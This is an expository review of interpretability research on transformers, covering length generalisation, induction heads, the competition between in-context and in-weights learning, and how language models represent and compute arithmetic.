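Test inputs can also differ from training inputs in length. A network that adds three-digit numbers correctly may fail on ten-digit ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs if a short program, using only operations that are easy for a transformer, solves the task at every length.

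A short program can copy a list in which no symbol occurs twice. It finds the current symbol in the original list and outputs the one after it. If symbols repeat, this program has no rule for choosing which occurrence to use. In experiments, transformers copied lists longer than those in training when the symbols were all different, but not when they repeated. Transformers trained on ordinary addition also failed on longer numbers. They did much better when the researchers marked the position of each digit and had them write the answer from right to left. These changes make the program for addition simpler.

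The conjecture explains why a task that is easy for people can be hard for a transformer. But it is hard to refute, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the idea more precise in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They proved that, on a certain class of tasks, an idealised learner biased towards simple solutions will generalise to inputs of all lengths once its training inputs are long enough. The proof does not show that ordinary training behaves like this learner.

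Chains of facts raise a similar problem, because an ordinary transformer needs another copy of the facts in later layers for each further step. According to Karmim and colleagues, work on implicit multi-hop reasoning (2025) found that transformers can learn longer chains in-distribution, but that the training data they need grows exponentially with the number of steps.

A network with shared layers can instead repeat the same lookup. Kohli and colleagues trained such networks on short chains and found that the networks could follow longer ones when the input passed through the layers more times than in training. Varying the number of passes during training worked best. But too many passes made the predictions worse, which limited the networks on very long chains.

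## When does a model use its prompt instead of answers memorised in its weights?

To answer a two-step question, Wang and colleagues' small transformer had to recall both facts from its weights. A language model can often get the answer from its prompt instead. For example, if a story has already mentioned Mrs Dursley, the model can predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs" even if the name never appeared in its training data.

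In-context learning is when a model uses the text in its prompt to do better on a task, without any change to its weights. The alternative is in-weights learning, in which training stores the answer itself in the weights. The choice between them is another case of memorising or generalising. Both lower the training loss, but a stored answer doesn't help with an unfamiliar name, whereas a method for finding answers in the prompt works for any name.

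### How an induction head works

The best-understood circuit for in-context learning is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works in a transformer with two attention layers and no layers of neurons. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. It compares a list of numbers at the current position, the query, with a list at each earlier position, the key, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

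Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", and each word is one token:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token** | Mrs | Dursley | saw | Mrs |
| **Added by the first layer** | (nothing) | follows "Mrs" | follows "Dursley" | follows "saw" |

A head in the first layer marks each token with its predecessor. At position 4, a head in the second layer, called the induction head, uses the current token, "Mrs", as its query. The query matches the key at position 2, which is marked "follows Mrs", so the head copies the token there and raises the logit for "Dursley". A one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, because the key at position 2 would describe only "Dursley" and not the token before it.

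The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it doesn't depend on a stored table of names. Olsson and colleagues test for such heads in other models using repeated sequences of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. More than one mechanism fits this definition. In the language model GPT-2, they saw signs of a version in which an earlier head attends to the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

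### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose during the period from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

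Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall training loss. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, a model got better at completing repeated mentions of "The Dursleys". It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and an induction head would predict it again.

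Two things that appear together may still have a common cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each key mix in the key of the previous token,

new *k*ⱼ = *s* × *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) × *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where training chooses *s* between 0 and 1. This does the job of the first-layer head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

They also ablated heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had layers of neurons, the ablations left more room for other explanations, because attention and neurons can work together. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and graded their evidence accordingly:

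| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with neurons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Induction heads do some in-context learning** | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| **Induction heads do most of it** | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper has only about 15 training snapshots for the large models. It also notes that models may learn to combine heads across layers in general during this period, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

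Copying a name is also very different from what people usually mean by in-context learning, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues found some heads that might connect the two. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a head that passed the test on random tokens also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another head matched categories. Given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on the categories of the words, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right categories. These hand-picked examples show what induction heads can do, but not how much of in-context learning they account for.

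### Ablations in larger models

Later researchers have run some of the missing ablations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads reduced language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), Crosbie and Shutova (2025) found that removing the strongest induction heads also significantly reduced performance on a range of language tasks.

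There is good evidence that larger models need their induction heads to use the prompt, but weaker evidence that these heads account for most of that ability. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head from small open models impaired their copying from the prompt, but removing the layer of neurons at the same depth did as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, removing the head changed the score by 1.41, and removing the neurons changed it by 2.16. Across eight models, those with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from the prompt, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

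Other kinds of attention head may also contribute to in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. These heads emerge later in training than induction heads. The sudden change that Olsson and colleagues described may therefore mark the start of in-context learning, before all its main parts are in place.

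### Rare classes and bursts of repetition

Training on text doesn't force a language model to use its prompt, since it could instead store as much of the text as possible in its weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated which properties of the training data affect whether a model uses its prompt. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The transformer received eight labelled drawings, followed by one more to label.

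Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In some training sequences, called bursty, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times in the prompt, so the network could copy its label from there instead. A second character also appeared three times in these sequences, so choosing the most common label would not work.

Afterwards, Chan and colleagues tested each strategy separately. To test in-context learning, they used characters absent from the training data and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1, so the network could get the correct labels only from the prompt. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from the training data that did not appear in the prompt, so the network could get the correct labels only from its weights.

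In Chan and colleagues' experiments, more bursty sequences improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did increasing it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. With more characters, each one appears less often, which makes its label harder to memorise. Using 20 different drawings of each character instead of one made the task harder, but hampered memorising more than copying from the prompt. Reddy (2023) also found that many classes and large variation within each class favour in-context learning.

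In these experiments the network learned one strategy at the expense of the other, whereas language models use both. Chan and colleagues trained a network to use both by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the character of rank *r* appears with probability proportional to 1/*r*^*z*. Word frequencies in many languages follow this pattern with *z* close to 1. With 1,600 characters and *z* = 1, the most common character makes up about 12.6% of the data and the rarest about 0.008%. The network memorised the ten most common characters and used the prompt for new ones. With a larger *z*, in-context learning declined.

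Frequent items can also delay the induction head. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a two-layer attention-only transformer that has to complete pairs of tokens. The model can memorise the frequent pairs but can complete the rare ones only from the prompt. The induction head forms later when a smaller share of the pairs is rare. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads also form more slowly when prompts are longer, and suggests that bursts help by bringing related items closer together.

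### How many tasks are enough?

Chan and colleagues varied the number of labels a network could memorise, whereas Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of whole tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with an input *x* and the output *w* · *x* plus random noise, and the network had to predict the outputs. Training used a fixed set of *M* tasks, but with new inputs and noise every time.

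This problem has two ideal solutions. A memorising predictor stores the *M* training tasks and finds which best fit the examples. A generalising predictor allows *w* to take any value and uses ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line while keeping its slope small unless the data support a larger one.

For example, suppose *w* is a single number, the training tasks were *w* = −1 and *w* = 2, and the noise has the variance used in the experiment, 0.25. If the true value is 1, an input of 1 gives an output of about 1. The two predictors then estimate *w* as follows:

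| Examples in the prompt (input 1, output 1) | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| **4** | 2.00 | 0.94 |

More examples in the prompt bring the generalising predictor closer to the right value, but they only make the memorising predictor put more weight on the nearest training task.

The memorising predictor is the best possible on the training tasks, so training should favour it however many tasks there are. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like it. With more, the transformer increasingly resembled the generalising predictor, ridge regression, and did better on new tasks. For an eight-layer transformer, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the network more like the memorising predictor below this threshold and more like the generalising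 predictor above it. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks.

Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold considerably, while more layers or larger embeddings raised it. Both effects make sense if a network generalises because it can't easily store all the tasks. But the threshold applies to one kind of equation with eight unknowns, and nobody has a comparable way of counting the tasks in a language model's training text.

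### The prompt-based strategy can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models for up to 50 million steps. They used 1,600 characters and only bursty sequences, so the prompt always contained the answer. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that in-context learning was fading.

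They describe this as the opposite of grokking, because a less general strategy replaces a more general one. They suggest this happens because attention always puts a little weight on the rest of the prompt, so it never picks out the matching example perfectly. A model that uses memorised labels doesn't have this limitation, so it can eventually reach a lower loss.

More characters, or a Zipf distribution with *z* = 1, delayed the fading. L2 regularisation, a penalty closely related to weight decay, prevented it for as long as training ran, if the penalty was not too strong. This suggests that the in-context solution needs a smaller parameter norm than the memorised one, as the general solution does in the efficiency argument. Weight decay on the layers of neurons or on the image encoder helped in-context learning to last, but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not. Earlier research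 had located memorised information in the neurons, so this result fits the idea that in-context learning fades because memorising displaces it.

### How the strategies help and hinder each other

If a model eventually relies on memorised answers, it is odd that in-context learning appears at all. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in a two-layer attention-only transformer. They trained it on 12,800 characters, with only two labelled drawings in each prompt.

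They first found that, by the end of training, the network could label a familiar character only if the right label was somewhere in the prompt, although the label could be next to the wrong drawing. This hybrid strategy relied on both memory and the prompt. To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the labels. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had 25, but the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. Asked about X, a network that copies from the prompt answers 25, while one that uses the hybrid strategy answers 24. The network usually answered 25 early in training and 24 by the end.

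The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch and kept copying a label from the prompt to the output. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token, as in an induction circuit, to attending to the current token. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved much as before, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer during training, the network kept the strategy it had at that point. These results are strong evidence that the two strategies share the second layer and compete over the first.

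Sharing also explains why in-context learning appears. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer from the end of the original run. Second layers from a network trained only on data for the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million training sequences. Layers from later in training were too specialised.

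Singh and colleagues summarised this in a small mathematical model with the loss

(*E*₁ + *μ*) × *E*₂ + *α*‖*a*‖²‖*d*‖².

Here *E*₁ is the error of the in-context strategy, which depends on the lists of numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and *E*₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy, which depends on the lists *d*, *b* and *c*. Progress on the shared lists *b* and *c* helps both strategies. The last term raises the loss if the model keeps both *a* and *d*. The in-context strategy appears first because *d* is longer than *a* and takes longer to learn. But as long as *μ* is above zero, only the hybrid strategy can reduce the loss to zero, so it eventually replaces the in-context strategy.

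If *μ* is zero, the faster strategy should last. To get closer to this condition in a real network, the researchers put an exact copy of the drawing to be labelled in the prompt, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer. The small model therefore correctly predicted how to change the outcome in a larger network, although the data were still labelled drawings.

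In this experiment, data that allowed memorising sped up the formation of induction heads, but in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, frequent pairs delayed it. The results may differ because of what memorising shares with the induction head. In the second study, memorising uses a separate direction in the weights and contributes nothing to the induction head.

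### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which strategy a network will use without examining its internals. They trained transformers on the regression task, on a version of the labelling task, and on guessing the mixture of coloured balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. For each task, they compared the network with a memorising predictor, which is given the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which is given only how the tasks are generated.

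They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two. If *p* is the weight on the memorising predictor, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *γN*^(1−*α*) Δ*L* − Δ*K*.

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. Δ*K* is how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, raised each estimate to a power *β*, and took the difference. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

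Early in training, *N* is small and the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. As training continues, the memorising predictor's lower loss counts for more and eventually outweighs its complexity. The two are equally strong at

*N* = (Δ*K* / (*γ*Δ*L*))^(1/(1−*α*)).

For example, if *α* were ½, doubling the ratio of Δ*K* to Δ*L* would quadruple the time until memorising takes over. Adding tasks increases Δ*K* and reduces Δ*L*, so the time grows faster than the number of tasks.

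With only three fitted parameters, *α*, *β* and *γ*, the formula matched the transformers' predictions closely. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average across many combinations of settings. But the formula assumes that only these two predictors matter, and it covers only sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also regard the link they draw between compressed file size and difficulty for a transformer as a crucial limitation.

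The formula helps explain why memorising takes over late in training on these tasks, whereas in grokking it gives way to generalising. In modular addition, the memorising and generalising circuits can both get every training answer right, so weight decay can determine which one prevails. In these tasks, the memorising predictor has a lower training loss, and this advantage accumulates over training.

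Wurgaft and colleagues' account also casts doubt on a fixed threshold for the number of tasks, because it implies that the threshold partly reflects how long the researchers trained the network. Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to the generalising predictor. In the urn experiment, however, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. If there are so many tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers, this drift could take impractically long.

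The effect of model size is less clear. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider layers of neurons memorised more, and Raventós and colleagues found that networks with larger embeddings needed more tasks to generalise. But Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that larger embeddings made in-context learning stronger and slower to fade, which they attribute to less competition for space. We therefore can't tell from small networks whether larger language models will rely more or less on their prompts.

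### Does it fade in language models?

The experiments on task thresholds and fading all used synthetic tasks. In their 2023 experiment closest to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models, grouped into 3,200 classes. In-context learning faded there too, and sooner than with the drawings, but the network still only had to label items.

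In the language models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the benefit of a longer prompt stayed at about 0.4 until the end of training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* follows individual heads in models that grow deeper during training by copying their own layers. Most of the strongest induction heads at the end came from heads that had formed early and were then copied and trained further. Neither result shows in-context learning fading. Singh and colleagues suggest that it is protected in language models by the many rare words and skewed distribution of language, conditions that delayed fading in their experiments.

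This evidence is incomplete because a model can keep its ability to copy from the prompt while increasingly preferring a memorised answer when the two conflict. Olsson and colleagues also warn that a constant score does not mean the mechanism behind it stays the same. A more direct test would use versions of a language model saved at different stages of training. Researchers could give each version prompts that contradict something common in its training text, as the swapped labels do, and record which answer it chooses.

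## Do language models do arithmetic the way small networks do?

Nanda and colleagues' small transformer adds numbers as angles on circles. If a language model does the same, its activations for numbers should contain waves, and a later step should combine the waves of two numbers into the waves of their sum.

There is no obvious reason for a language model to work this way, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. The model could instead represent each number as a position along a line and add the positions. In the experiments below, models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

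### Waves in pretrained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of held-out questions correctly.

Applying the model's final output step to earlier layers showed that layers 20 to 30 rarely gave the exact answer but often came within 10 of it. Some parts of the model raised the logits of all numbers near the correct answer, 108. Others raised the logits of all even numbers, or of all numbers with the right last digit. A Fourier transform separated these contributions into long waves, which give the approximate size of the answer, and short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 repeats every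 ten numbers, so it can pick out a last digit.

To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the attention layers, the layers of neurons, or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Filtered layers | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| **Neurons** | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| **Both** | 5.9% | 27.1% |

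Without the neurons' long waves, the model's answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without the attention layers' short waves, its answers were off by less than 6. This is good causal evidence that the fine-tuned model estimates the size of the answer separately from working out its last digit.

The evidence for other models is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found the same short waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they had not fine-tuned, but this only shows that the waves are present. They couldn't inspect GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM-2, so they relied on these models' wrong answers, most of which were off by a multiple of 10. Any method that handles the last digit separately, including the one children learn at school, could produce such errors.

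### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98%. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the activations for a number *a* are approximately

*h*(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

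where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first entry is a line and each cosine and sine pair is a circle. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a spring. With a period of 10, the numbers 2, 12 and 22 are directly above one another. The models use four circles that share one line.

To add 27 and 35, a model that works this way would add their angles on each circle:

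| Part of the helix | 27 | 35 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Period 2** | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| **Period 5** | 144° | 0° | 144° | leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| **Period 10** | 252° | 180° | 72° | ends in 2 |
| **Period 100** | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | ends in 62 |
| **Line** | 27 | 35 | 62 | is about 62 |

The circle with period 100 gives the last two digits, but 62 and 63 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could confuse them. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. If the model scores each possible answer by adding the cosines from all four circles with equal weight, as in the small network, then 62 scores 4, while 61 and 63 score about 1.1. The next-highest scores are about 3.8, for 52 and 72, which differ from 62 only on the circle with period 100.

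GPT-J makes the mistakes we would expect from this. Of its wrong numeric answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the low answers came from a failure to carry, which would make them occur mostly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant sign of this. They think the errors arise when the model reads the answer from the helix, and that a general tendency to give smaller numbers makes low answers more common.

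A line alone would be much less reliable. Adding positions along a very accurate line fitted to GPT-J's numbers gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while the model itself got more than 80% right.

They also tested the helix by changing the model's activations. In the example above, they would give the model a sum with a different first number, replace that number's activations with those for 27, and measure how much the logit for 62 rises. In GPT-J, inserting the full activations at the most effective layer raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 on average. Inserting only the fitted helix, which has nine components, raised it by 7.21. The best nine components from a standard compression method raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

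In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices, though they suspect trigonometric identities. The clock and pizza algorithms differ at this step, so the evidence doesn't show which one GPT-J uses, if either.

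The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama than of the other two models, which suggests that Llama uses additional methods. In GPT-J, the standard compression did better than the helix on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a larger exception in a newer model, Gemma4-12B-it. They identified 22 directions in its activations that they could use to change its answer to a sum. Using only the 11 directions most closely aligned with waves produced 23% of the effect of using all 22, compared with 84% in a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and they took their measurements in layer 43 of 48, close to the output. Either may have contributed to the low figure, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that every language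 model depends on waves to the same extent.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

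Plotting each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 showed that many responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, when the result left a particular remainder when divided by a fixed number, or when the two numbers were equal.

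Several such rules can together identify an answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and of these, only 158 fits the third. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because each rule makes a small contribution and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

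They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, then switched off the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. Switching off the neurons whose rules apply to a problem also did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

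These interventions show that the rules describe something real about what the neurons do, but the labels are approximate. The researchers chose the possible rules by looking at the neurons, then counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated it most.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as somewhere between a robust algorithm and memorisation. The rules generalise by the definition used here, since a rule about results between 150 and 180 helps with sums the model has never seen, but they do so imperfectly. When the model got a problem wrong, more of its neurons had relevant rules than when it got one right, but together those neurons raised the right answer's logit by slightly less.

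To see how the rules develop, the researchers examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The final set of rules built up gradually, and switching off the relevant neurons reduced accuracy in every version. They saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. However, the earliest version they examined, from step 23,000, could already do arithmetic well, so they would have missed any memorising stage before it.

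Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, uses a similar mixture. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced two parallel pathways for addition, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 95. A reader's review of the paper describes features that work like entries in a lookup table. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

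These pathways closely resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. They also show how memorising can be part of a general method. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so a model can easily memorise the whole table and use it in every sum.

### Two descriptions of one computation?

Much of the disagreement between the helix and the narrow rules arises because the helix describes what the model's activations represent, while the rules describe when individual neurons respond. A neuron that reads one part of the circle with period 10 will respond to numbers with a particular last digit, so it will appear to follow a rule about last digits. A neuron that reads a long wave will respond to a range of numbers.

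Kantamneni and Tegmark found that waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 described the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons well. When they replaced the real inputs with these fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues, who had studied the same model, accept that waves are part of the mechanism. McCracken and colleagues described the small networks similarly, as having neurons that each narrow down the answer.

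But the two accounts are not equivalent. Nikankin and colleagues list rules for the four operations that include remainders after division by numbers such as 7 and 13, which none of the four circles represents. They also describe the rules as independent of one another, whereas an algorithm needs its neurons to work together. In He and colleagues' small network, for example, evenly spread phases cancel the errors of individual neurons. Looking at neurons one at a time can't show whether they work together.

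A model may also use several methods at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the clock may be only one of several. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models generally work through parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, and that different combinations of them may be enough for the same task. If so, we should ask how much each mechanism contributes to an answer, rather than look for a single algorithm.

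### One adding mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

Calendar questions match the small networks' task more closely, because months and weekdays do wrap around. Earlier research had found that language models represent both on circles. On a circle of 12 months, August is at 240° and a step of six months is 180°. They add up to 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of February. A model could therefore answer "What month is six months after August?" with the same algorithm as the small networks, using a period of 12.

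Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does arithmetic differently from small networks. To work out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the step was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions.

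Feucht and colleagues looked for a small set of directions that carry the answer, trained so that swapping the activations along them between two questions also swaps the answers. For all the tasks, the model combined the two inputs in layer 18, at the last position of the question. They then swapped activations between tasks:

- **From sums to months:** when they took the activations for 6 + 8 and inserted them into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. Across the three calendar tasks, the success rate at layer 18 was at least 40%.
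- **From months to sums:** when they inserted the activations for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

The second experiment also distinguishes 3 from 15, although both mean March. A circle with period 12 would put them at the same point, so layer 18 must represent the sum before it wraps. On month questions the model got wrong, the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

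The extra 100 is consistent with the helix, because *n* and *n* + 100 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. Only the helix's linear part or a circle with a longer period can distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never represents the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small.

The researchers found the familiar waves in layer 18, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They located the waves using only ordinary sums, then changed them while the model answered calendar questions. The model's answers shifted towards the sum that the changed waves represented, but the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal. So the waves affect the answer, but at their usual strength they may not be enough to determine it.

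The model has a circle of months at the position of the word "August", but at the last position, a circle for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 has combined the inputs. Like the spare circles in Zhong and colleagues' small network, the circle of months is misleading evidence of how the model adds.

### How the neurons work together

Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, account for most of the layer's contribution to adding numbers. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86%.

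At least in this layer, the 28 neurons calculate together in groups, although each one looks like a separate, narrow rule. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another when two even numbers make an even sum. The neurons in a group have the same period. Each adds a fixed direction to the activations, with a strength that depends on the inputs, and the total points to the correct angle on the group's circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the group with period 10 points to 2, the last digit of 22.

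These neurons may also help with the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't explain. Each neuron in Llama computes two values from its input and multiplies them, which the neurons in GPT-J can't do. The trigonometric identities require products of this kind. On calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the number of steps. On ordinary sums, however, both values depend on both numbers, so it's still unclear whether Llama uses the identities.

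Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that require addition. They also didn't work out how the later layers convert 14 into February.

### Why training on text might lead to a different solution

Small networks trained on modular addition learn frequencies that depend largely on their random starting weights. The periods in language models are much more consistent, and 2, 5 and 10 appear in several models. This is probably because people write numbers in base ten. Last digits and round numbers matter in prices, dates and measurements, so waves with these periods are useful even when a model isn't adding.

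Zhou and colleagues showed that such waves can come from pretraining. When they trained GPT-2-XL on their addition questions from random starting weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy without developing the short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54%. But when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept these fixed, it reached 100% from all five random starts.

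The larger network did not learn circles on its own, although a one-layer transformer learns them for modular addition. This may be because placing numbers along a line already gives nearly correct answers to ordinary sums, so a network can lower its loss a lot before it needs short waves. A line works badly for addition modulo 113, because 112 and 0 are neighbours but would be at opposite ends.

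A language model must also learn many tasks with the same weights. A circle of 12 would help with months but not with weekdays or prices, while one adding mechanism helps with all of them and needs only a conversion at the end. Llama has enough layers to add first and convert later, whereas a one-layer network has to do everything at once. Consistent with this, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, though it could answer most of the calendar questions.

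Nobody has shown that Llama adds the way it does because its tasks must share weights. Researchers could test this by training small networks of several depths on both ordinary addition and addition modulo 7, 12 and 24. If the need to share weights matters, the deeper networks should build a single addition circuit as the number of tasks grows, while networks trained on one modulus should keep a circle specific to that modulus.

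## Do language models memorise first and generalise later?

Small networks that grok usually train on the same few thousand examples hundreds or thousands of times. In pretraining, the main stage of its training, a language model usually goes through a vast amount of text about once. *How much do language models memorize?* gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

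The first time a model trains on a passage, its loss on that passage measures how well it predicts unseen text. If nearly all the training text is new, training loss and test loss must stay close, so the model can't fit its training data long before it generalises. When Nanda and colleagues gave a small transformer new sums at every step, the two losses fell together.

Pretraining text also mixes web pages, books, code and scientific articles, which a model may learn at different speeds. In modular addition, the held-out sums are the same task as the training sums. Language models have no test set this clean, because developers train them to predict the next token but judge them on maths problems or exam questions, some of which may be in the training text.

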